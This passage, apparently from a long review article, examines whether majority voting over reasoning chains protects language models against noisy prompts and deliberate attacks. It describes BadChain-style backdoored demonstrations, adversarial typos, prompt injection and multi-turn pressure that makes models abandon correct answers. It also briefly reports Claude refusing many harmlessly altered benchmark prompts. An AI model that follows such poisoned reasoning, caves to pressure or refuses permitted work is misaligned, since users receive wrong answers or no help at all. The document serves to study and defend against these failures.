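With inaccurate steps in the base-9 demonstrations, this raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy to 53.7%, from 13.1% for one sample and 18.5% for ordinary voting. Even at the highest noise level it scored 48.4%. The results at the middle level show which parts of the method matter:

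| Method, base-9 addition with four inaccurate steps per demonstration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample from the flawed prompt | 10.1% |
| Ordinary vote | 15.3% |
| Clean demonstration added, flawed ones unchanged | 31.7% |
| Flawed demonstrations rewritten, clean one left out of the final prompts | 49.7% |
| Flawed demonstrations rewritten, clean one included | 58.7% |

(Another table in the paper gives 17.3% for the ordinary vote.) Most of the improvement came from changing the prompt. Removing the flawed demonstrations would not have been enough, since one clean demonstration alone gave a single-sample accuracy of 24.8%. The model learned something from the rewritten demonstrations that it had not learned from the clean one.

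The method needs a model that can do the rewriting. At the same noise level, Gemini-Pro's accuracy rose from 32.3% with ordinary voting to 76.7%. Llama-2-70B scored 2.7%, slightly below its ordinary vote, and on family relations it scored 39.7%, against 46.0% for the vote. Mixtral, another open model, reached only 4.7% on base-9 addition and did better (12.5%) when Zhou and colleagues just added the clean demonstration. The second step also depends on the demonstrations' answers being right. If one were wrong, the filter would discard a correct rewriting and keep one that reproduced the error.

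### Irrelevant sentences in the question

Voting did much better when the disturbance was in the question instead of the demonstrations. Shi and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K's training set and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Maria spends $8 on a bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she'll spend on soap in a year. The added sentence says that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. They varied the topic, names and numbers in these sentences to produce 58,052 altered problems, and tested a sample of 4,000.

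The experiments used a version of GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) with four kinds of prompt: ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations, a plain instruction to think step by step, least-to-most prompting (where the model first splits the problem into smaller questions), and prompts where the model writes a Python program. The vote used 20 samples at a temperature of 0.7, and the single chain used greedy decoding. Accuracies are in percent, before and after the added sentence.

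| Prompt | One chain | Gap | Vote over 20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought demonstration | 95.0 → 72.4 | 22.6 | 96.0 → 88.1 | 7.9 |
| Instruction only | 44.0 → 29.0 | 15.0 | 76.0 → 64.3 | 11.7 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 → 77.5 | 16.5 | 99.0 → 93.4 | 5.6 |
| Python program | 83.0 → 54.4 | 28.6 | 91.0 → 74.6 | 16.4 |

Voting narrowed the gap between accuracy with and without mistakes for every kind of prompt. With chain-of-thought demonstrations, it cut the gap by about two-thirds, raising accuracy from 76% to 92% of its level without mistakes.

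The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference from the tests with flawed demonstrations. Shi and colleagues included only problems that at least one of their prompting techniques could solve. On such easy problems, the correct answer presumably has a large enough lead that one stray sentence can shrink it without changing the winner. The wrong answers may also have been more varied. In the soap problem, where the correct answer is $48, three kinds of prompt led to the wrong answers $96, $960 and $192. If samples from a single prompt also go wrong in different ways, the wrong votes will be divided among several answers.

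The selection may also exaggerate how much the irrelevant sentences distracted the model. The greedy chain may have only narrowly solved some of the 100 problems, so almost any change to the text, relevant or not, could have caused an error. Testing the model on harmless rewordings of the same problems would have shown how much of the 22.6-point drop was due to the sentences being irrelevant.

Shi and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right with every added sentence they tested. By this measure, voting raised accuracy with chain-of-thought demonstrations from 6% to 30%. The best combination, least-to-most prompting with a vote, reached 45%, so at least one irrelevant sentence still led the vote to a wrong answer on more than half of the problems. The correct answer was among the 20 samples for 99.7% of the altered problems,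 but with chain-of-thought demonstrations the vote failed to choose it in nearly 12% of cases.

Irrelevant sentences did the most harm when they were on the same topic as the problem. With one chain, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on-topic and 80.7% when it was off-topic. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. That is about a third of the improvement from voting, but it requires only one extra sentence in the prompt instead of 19 extra chains.

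### Do newer models still get distracted?

Later tests on models newer than code-davinci-002, which dates from 2022, still found large losses. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated word problems from diagrams of which quantity depends on which, so they could add a chosen number of irrelevant quantities without changing the path to the solution. On problems with five reasoning steps, going from one irrelevant quantity to fifteen lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. One wrong equation anywhere in the chain counted as failure. Final-answer accuracy also fell, but it stayed relatively high. Both results came from general chat models prompted with five demonstrations, so they do not show how a reasoning model would perform.

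Reasoning models resist distraction better than ordinary models, though not completely. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant information to mathematics problems in Bangla. On one set of problems, the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. The reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, and they wrote about five times as many tokens per problem as the ordinary models. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), which also used Bangla problems, two irrelevant additions reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 by about 20%. Some of these losses may be specific to languages that are less common in training data.

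The strongest models seem to cope well with changes in format. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed alterations to the text of AIME problems and found most frontier models largely resilient, except Claude, which refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and some alterations reduced it to zero. These alterations change how the text looks without adding false information, so they test something different from NoRa.

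Whether a vote would recover these losses depends on whether the distraction scatters the wrong answers or makes them agree. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that a model's entropy, its uncertainty about the next token, rose steadily with the number of distractors. If that uncertainty spreads wrong answers over many values, voting can help. But the same paper found that a small Qwen3 reasoning model gave much more weight to the distracting text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. If many samples use the same irrelevant number in the same way, they will agree on a wrong answer.

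A model's own earlier work can also distract it. When *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* had open-weight models solve several unrelated problems in one response, accuracy declined on the later ones. The paper attributes this decline to the earlier reasoning interfering with the model's attention. Separate samples avoid this interference.

### Continuing from a corrupted chain

A model sometimes has to continue reasoning it didn't write, such as another model's half-finished solution. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, tested what happens when that reasoning contains a mistake. They used GSM8K questions that a model had answered correctly in all four attempts. They cut one of its correct chains at the start or after a quarter, half or three-quarters of its length, and replaced roughly the next tenth with a plausible but misleading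 passage written by GPT-5. The model then continued from there.

All four models tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, usually followed the mistake. Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer in only 14.7% of cases, and the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, did so in 12.4%. These results look worse than those of Silver and colleagues, who found that open models could often repair errors inserted into their chains. The kind of error may explain the difference, since GPT-5 wrote the passages given to these four models to be misleading.

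Li and colleagues didn't test voting here, but their set-up suggests how it might perform. If every sample continues from the same corrupted chain, the corruption acts like a flaw in the prompt. With 15% of continuations correct, a vote would succeed only on questions where the wrong answers were widely scattered. Ordinary self-consistency avoids this problem because it starts each chain from the beginning. For the questions in this test, discarding the corrupted chain and starting again would probably work better than voting over its continuations, since the model had already solved each question four times from the beginning.

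Their own solution was to train the models to recover from mistakes. One model plays two roles. As the polluter, it rewrites part of a correct chain and earns a reward if the continuation ends in a wrong answer. As the agent, it continues the rewritten chain and earns a reward for the correct answer. As the agent improves, the polluter has to introduce mistakes that are harder to recover from.

The difficulty is that recoveries are rare at first. The training method compares the scores $R_i$ of several attempts at the same problem and reinforces each attempt according to

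$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average score, $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing. With a 2% chance of recovery and eight attempts, this would happen 85% of the time.

Li and colleagues therefore showed the model both the correct passage and the corrupted one, had it write a short correction, and trained it to produce that correction when it sees only the corrupted version. These are Qwen3-8B's results, in percent:

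| Training | Correct after a corrupted passage | Correct on clean GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 84.9 |
| Two roles, no example corrections | 44.4 | 87.3 |
| Two roles, corrections written by GPT-5 | 66.9 | 89.9 |
| Two roles, corrections written by the model itself | 98.7 | 93.7 |

Training the model on its own corrections worked better than training it on corrections from GPT-5, a much stronger model. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the smaller model would seldom have written GPT-5's corrections itself, so learning to imitate them required larger changes to the network, and the model learned less from each example.

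The final score of 98.7% comes from a narrow test. A new model wrote the corrupted passages, but the cutting points and passage lengths matched those used in training, and the tested model could already solve the questions. The starting score of 84.9% on clean grade-school problems is also puzzling, because Althoubi measured 94.8% on the harder MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled. This gap suggests that the test settings lowered the starting score, so some of the later improvement on clean questions may come from adapting to those settings.

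### How far an input change carries through the chain

In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study mathematically whether a long enough chain eventually dilutes any flaw in the input. They treat reasoning as one operation repeated many times, where each step takes in the original input and the previous step's result. They then compare two runs whose inputs differ slightly and ask how far apart the results can end up.

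Their main assumption is that the operation is smooth. After each step, the difference between the two runs is at most a fixed fraction of the difference before it, plus a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. They also assume the fraction is below one, so each step shrinks the difference left by the previous step. But every step also uses the input again, which adds some of the difference back.

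Suppose each step halves the difference carried over from the previous step, and the flawed input adds at most 1 unit at each step. The difference can be up to 1 after the first step, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it never exceeds 2. The effect of the flaw is therefore limited, but a longer chain doesn't reduce that limit to zero. The answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the change to the input is small enough. A larger change may still be harmless, because the actual difference can be smaller than these upper limits.

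Wang, Zhang and colleagues also conclude that longer chains reduce the effect of an input change. Their formula supports this only if the difference at the first step is larger than the level at which the differences eventually settle. Under their definitions it can't be larger, because no difference carries over from an earlier step. The limit rises with the number of steps until it levels off, as in the example.

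The evidence that longer chains make answers less sensitive to a prompt's wording is experimental. Researchers gave four open models many differently worded prompts for each question and measured how much the final answers varied, with 0 meaning that they were all the same. On MATH, the average was 0.475 for Llama-2-7B and 0.097 for Qwen3-8B, which tended to reason at the greatest length and was also the most accurate of the four. When the researchers asked for specific numbers of steps, from 1 to 16, the variation fell as the chains got longer, then leveled off. The models didn't always write the number of steps requested, so the researchers counted the actual steps afterwards. The chains they compared may therefore have differed in more than length.

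They also prove, for a simplified version of the network inside a language model, that the guarantee weakens as the numbers representing the input and the intermediate results get larger. In the real models, answers varied more when the numbers representing the input were larger (a correlation of 0.51), but the link with the size of the intermediate results was weak (0.23).

Their measure of variation compares different prompts, while self-consistency samples from just one. Taking more samples can remove the variation that comes from random sampling. But if two wordings of a prompt have different most probable answers, taking more samples for each only makes it more certain that the two votes will disagree. Averaging over the wordings requires input smoothing, which takes a vote over altered copies of the input.

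## How much protection does voting give against deliberate attack?

The false steps in NoRa's demonstrations weren't aimed at any particular answer. An attacker can test many changes to a prompt on the model and keep the one that works best. Every sample in a vote then starts from the same manipulated prompt.

How well the vote protects the user depends on how often a single chain ends in the attacker's answer. Suppose the only other possible answer is the correct one, so that the attacker needs more than half of the votes. These are the attacker's chances of winning:

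| Attack succeeds on one chain | Vote over 5 | Vote over 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 16.3% | 0.4% |
| 70% of the time | 83.7% | 99.6% |

Voting suppresses an attack that works only occasionally, but strengthens one that makes the wrong answer the most probable. Bahuguna measured the same effect on unaltered science questions, but in an attack, someone chooses which wrong answer to promote.

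Voting also makes repeated attempts less effective. If an attacker can submit the weaker attack ten times, at least one attempt succeeds 97% of the time against single chains, 83% against votes over five chains and about 3.5% against votes over 41. But the attacker could instead use those attempts to look for a manipulation that succeeds on 70% of chains, and larger votes would then make that manipulation more likely to succeed.

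When a question has more than two possible answers and the vote is taken over many chains, an attack that succeeds on 30% of them wins if the correct answer gets 25% and the rest are scattered across other answers. Targeting one particular answer helps the attacker because it concentrates wrong votes that might otherwise be split.

An attack that succeeds on 70% of all chains may have a 70% chance on every question, or it may always succeed on 70% of the questions and never on the others. A majority vote over five chains raises the success rate to 84% in the first case and leaves it at 70% in the second, so the average success rate alone doesn't show how voting will affect an attack.

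### A vote over poisoned demonstrations

In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) directly tested voting against an attack. They added a false reasoning step to some of the demonstrations, changed the answers in those demonstrations to match, and marked the user's question so that the model would treat it like the altered examples. On arithmetic problems, they wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by 2.1. Such an attacker could be a dishonest service that writes prompts for its customers, or someone who intercepts prompts on the way to the model.

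The tests covered four models, six sets of mathematical, commonsense and symbolic questions, and two kinds of marker. The defender either took one chain or voted over ten. Xiang and colleagues report two success rates. One measures whether the attack took hold, even if the model's own mistakes spoiled the final answer. The other counts only the exact answer the attacker wanted. These are averages over the twelve combinations of question set and marker, in percent, for one chain and then for the vote:

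| Model | Attack took hold | Exact answer the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 81.9 → 88.1 | 59.8 → 68.6 |
| Llama 2 | 76.4 → 75.6 | 37.1 → 39.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.5 → 91.6 | 50.1 → 62.6 |
| GPT-4 | 96.0 → 98.0 | 80.2 → 86.0 |

Xiang and colleagues report that, by the first measure, voting raised the attack's success rate or left it the same in 41 of the 48 combinations of model, question set and marker, though their printed figures give 42, including seven ties. By the second measure, voting raised the rate in 39 combinations and lowered it in five. The largest increase was on GSM8K with PaLM 2, from 48.9% to 72.7%. On the same questions and with the same marker, voting reduced the rate for GPT-3.5 from 60.1% to 51.2%.

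In all four models, voting changed the second measure more in the attacker's favour than the first. This is probably because the model has to solve the problem correctly before it can multiply the result by 2.1. Voting reduces accidental errors in solving the problem, as it does on clean questions, so the final answer is more likely to be the attacker's number.

A user who tested GPT-4 on ordinary questions would have seen no sign of the attack. On GSM8K questions without the marker, GPT-4 with voting scored 96.2% when given the altered demonstrations and 94.7% when given clean ones. Accuracy did fall noticeably in some other cases, such as with Llama 2.

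These models are now old. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) used a similar attack on two open reasoning models from 2025. GPT-OSS-20B included the false step in 81.9% of its responses and gave the attacker's final answer in 80.8%. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 86.7% and 83.3%. The paper's main results don't include a vote, so BadChain is still the most direct evidence on voting. Success rates this high suggest that a vote would favour the attacker on most questions, though only a new test could confirm this.

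### Typing errors chosen to do harm

An attacker can also lower accuracy without putting anything false in the prompt. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, added typing errors such as doubled letters, missing letters and extra spaces. Their program finds the words that most affect the model's output, tries errors in them, and keeps the version that brings the model closest to a stock reply that it can't answer. The table compares four such errors with errors in random places, using accuracy on GSM8K in percent:

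| Model | Original questions | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 40.3 | 29.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 |

Random errors did little harm to two of the three models, but deliberately chosen errors lowered the accuracy of each of them by at least 10 points. With eight chosen errors, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to 19.2%.

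Typing errors chosen to attack one model also lowered the accuracy of others. The errors that affected Vicuna-33B came from attacks on Mistral-7B. On a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, eight such errors lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 72% to 58% and GPT-4's from 88% to 81%. GPT-4's 7-point loss isn't negligible, though Gan and colleagues conclude that typing errors have a negligible effect on a model that understands text as well as people do. Errors chosen for GPT-4 itself might have done more damage.

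Here too, whether a vote would recover this accuracy depends on how widely the wrong answers scatter. In one example from the study, the typing errors "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has" led a model to reverse the relationship between this year's and last year's figures, a misreading that many chains could share. The attack is designed to stop the model from answering correctly, without favouring a particular wrong number, so its errors may scatter more than BadChain's. But an attacker who knew the defender was voting could keep only the typing errors that changed the result of the vote.

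### Repeated challenges to a correct answer

An attacker may also keep disputing a correct answer during a conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight follow-up messages in random order. In some they only asked whether the model was sure, in some they claimed that experts or most people disagreed, and in others they proposed a particular wrong answer.

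| Model | Correct at first | Average accuracy during the challenges | Abandoned the correct answer at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 6% |
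| GPT-OSS | 88.7% | 98.5% | 5% |

(The last two columns cover only the questions that each model first answered correctly.)

Eight of the nine reasoning models did better than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on a score that penalises early mistakes more heavily than late ones. But Claude-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had lower simple average accuracy than GPT-4o, which averaged 91.3%. Models that answered more questions correctly at first also had to defend answers to harder questions, which may explain part of the difference. Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most effective or second most effective challenge against every model.

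Voting over new replies in the same conversation wouldn't remove the pressure, because the same challenges, and any earlier reply in which the model gave in, would influence every sample. Starting again from the original question would remove both, but it would also remove any useful correction the other person had made.

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested a defence that had worked on ordinary models. It writes the model's confidence score next to each earlier answer in the conversation. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the sentence that states the answer. GPT-5.1's average accuracy was 98.3% with this defence, 98.5% with no defence, and 98.9% when random numbers replaced the real scores.

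The scores failed because they were nearly the same for right and wrong answers. They averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and their AUROC for telling right from wrong was only 0.57. Showing a model a high score beside every answer does not help it defend the correct ones. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that a long chain of reasoning makes the model highly confident whether or not its answer is right.

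Their further claim that random scores work better is doubtful. Without any defence, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 98.5% in this experiment, which left only 1.5 points to gain, and 98.9% in the main one. That 0.4-point difference between undefended runs is about as large as the supposed benefit of random scores. They did not test confidence scores based on agreement between samples.

### One longer chain as a defence

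Voting doesn't change each chain's chance of failure, but longer reasoning may reduce it. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, using two of the company's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models arithmetic and competition problems with a marked passage and told them to ignore it. The attacker controlled that passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7.

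Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any given length, the success rate tended towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. One printed chain of thought shows how this can happen. The attack contained many multiplication problems with the answer 42. The chain raised the option of following the pattern, then returned to the instruction to ignore that passage and worked out 66 × 53 = 3,498.

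The same thing happened when the attacker put instructions in a web page that the model had to read to answer a factual question. In most settings, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Neither model had been trained against these particular attacks.

Longer reasoning and voting can work together. If longer reasoning cuts an attack's success rate from 70% to 30% of chains, a vote over five chains, which would have raised the success rate before, now lowers it to 16%. Zaremba and colleagues took several samples per prompt to measure success rates but didn't compare longer reasoning with a vote that used the same amount of computation, so their results don't show which works better.

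They also found several exceptions:

- Very short reasoning sometimes protected the model, because multiplying the answer by 7 also takes some work. In those cases the attack's success rose before it fell.
- An attacker can try to make the model reason less. One prompt did this effectively with o1-mini but had much less effect on o1-preview.
- For a given reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of chains than in typical ones. Zaremba and colleagues describe models stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker might cause on purpose. Harder inputs could also produce both long chains and more failures.
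- Attackers who could directly set the numbers that represent their text inside the model succeeded almost every time if nothing limited those numbers. Ordinary users don't have this access.
- When the rules themselves were open to interpretation, more reasoning didn't reliably help.

Later results on other reasoning models show that the benefit has limits. Two of the nine models in the multi-turn test gave up many correct answers, and the attack on demonstrations succeeded on more than 80% of responses from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B. OpenAI's prompts told the model which passage to ignore, so a model that reasoned for longer had a rule to check against. In BadChain, however, the poisoned demonstrations look like legitimate instructions from the user, so a model can follow them carefully, however long it reasons, and still reach the attacker's answer.

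### Voting over altered copies of the input

Zaremba and colleagues trace input smoothing to randomized smoothing for image models, which takes a consensus over many altered copies of a picture. An attack that depends on exact details of the input may fail on most copies and leave the majority answer unchanged.

Some versions come with a guarantee, and an example with demonstrations shows where it comes from. Suppose a user has ten demonstrations and an attacker has poisoned one. The user builds many prompts, each with three demonstrations chosen at random, and votes over the results. Only 30% of the prompts contain the poisoned demonstration, and the attack can't affect the other 70%. If $\delta$ is the share of prompts that the attacker can affect, no answer's share of the votes can change by more than $\delta$, and the gap between two answers can't change by more than $2\delta$. The attack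 therefore can't have changed the winner if

$$\hat{p}(\text{winner}) - \hat{p}(\text{runner-up}) > 2\delta$$

In this example, a lead of more than 60 percentage points is enough, and the user can check the lead without knowing which demonstration is poisoned. In ordinary self-consistency, every sample contains the poisoned demonstration, so $\delta$ is 1 and no lead is large enough.

The guarantee depends on knowing how much the attacker can change. With two poisoned demonstrations out of ten, 53% of the prompts contain at least one, and the required lead exceeds 100 points. Using one demonstration per prompt would reduce the required lead to 40 points, but the model might then answer less accurately. The example also assumes that the attacker hasn't changed the question in a way that works without the poisoned demonstrations, since the question appears in every copy. With a limited number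 of copies, the vote shares are only estimates, so the user needs a somewhat larger lead. The guarantee means only that the attack did not change the winning answer, which may have been wrong anyway.

Zaremba and colleagues similarly say that, for smoothing in general, the alterations must suit the attacks the defender expects. They also cite earlier work on defending language models by paraphrasing the input. Paraphrasing can lower accuracy, and an attacker may find a prompt that turns into the intended attack when the defender paraphrases it.

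Xiang and colleagues found that altering prompts can make a model much less accurate, although they changed each prompt once and didn't hold a vote. Rearranging the reasoning steps in the demonstrations reduced the attack's success with GPT-4 on GSM8K from 97.0% to 37.7%, but accuracy on clean prompts fell from 91.2% to 83.6%. Rearranging all the words in those steps reduced the attack's success to 0.4%, but accuracy fell to 53.5%. A vote over copies altered this heavily would combine much less accurate answers.

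### Inspecting the reasoning

Voting counts final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024), the model is shown a demonstration of careful step-by-step analysis and answers again. GPT-4 then checks for contradictions, flagging a response if the new answer differs from the original, if the steps reveal a hidden rule, or if they don't support the conclusion.

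The first test used an attack that makes the model choose option C whenever a marker appears. This attack gives the model no argument for C, so careful reasoning tends to expose it. Across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, the method detected between 71.5% and 95% of the manipulated inputs. It also flagged between 3% and 28% of clean inputs on three of the sets, and between 57% and 77% on AQuA, the algebra questions. Reasoning often changes a model's answer even without an attack, especially in mathematics, and the method treats the change as a sign of attack.

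BadChain is harder to detect because its false step supports the attacker's answer. On GSM8K, the method caught 77% of BadChain's manipulated inputs with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini, but only 52% and 38% on a task that required joining the last letters of words. It flagged at most 1% of clean inputs in these tests.

Tests by other researchers gave mixed results. When Truong and Le used the method with GPT-OSS-20B, the false step still appeared in 60% to 64% of responses. In *STAR*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B against one version of BadChain and found an AUROC of 0.996 on GSM8K, but only 0.834 on StrategyQA and 0.706 on the last-letter task.

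Park and colleagues' own detector asks how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. It computes the probability of each token $r_t$ twice, once with the prompt $x$ and once with only the earlier reasoning, and takes the difference of the logarithms:

$$s_t = \log P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \log P(r_t \mid r_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of 90% with the prompt and 0.9% without it scores 4.6. One with 90% both times scores zero. The detector keeps a running total, subtracts a fixed amount $k$ at each token and never lets the total fall below zero:

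$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

The detector raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. This is meant to catch false steps that may read smoothly but would be very unlikely without the manipulated prompt. Extra samples can't reveal such steps, because the vote never compares the samples with what the model would write without that prompt.

On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.988 for all three attacks and all five question sets. Setting the threshold was harder. On Qwen3-8B, when the attack was in the general instructions, the detector's F1 score (which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector) was between 0.61 and 0.75. The threshold has to allow for ordinary reasoning, which also depends on the names and numbers in the prompt. The method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't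 provide.

### Retraining the model to reject false steps

Truong and Le changed the model itself. They created prompts with poisoned demonstrations and had a clean model write responses that point out the false step, ignore it and solve the problem normally. They then trained the target model on these responses, mixed with ordinary examples so that it wouldn't treat every prompt as poisoned. A second round of training taught it to favor the good responses over poisoned or overcautious ones.

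On GSM8K, this defence raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy under attack from about 10% to 92.2%, and the false step appeared in fewer than 1% of responses. Both rounds of training mattered. After the first round alone, the model wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean prompts, and its accuracy on clean prompts fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. After the second round, it wrongly flagged only 1.0%, and its accuracy recovered to 91.7%. About 1,000 training examples were enough for most of the benefit.

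Resampling can't produce this change, because every sample comes from the same trained model. This limitation matters even more when an attacker has corrupted the model's training, so that the model inserts a false step without any poisoned demonstrations. Truong and Le also tested their training on a GPT-OSS-20B corrupted this way, and it reduced the share of responses containing the false step from 97.9% to less than 1%. The model's accuracy under attack on GSM8K recovered only to 72.4%, because the corruption had also damaged its ordinary reasoning.

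The defence carried over to different tasks. GPT-OSS-20B scored 88.5% on arithmetic under attack after training only on multiple-choice examples. It is less clear how well the defence would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack. Truong and Le say that the two markers used in testing were not in the training data, yet they name the same two as examples when they describe the training set. Training and testing also used the same kinds of false steps. Truong and Le acknowledge that they did not test attacks that depend on a question's topic or purpose, where there may be no odd phrase for the model to detect.
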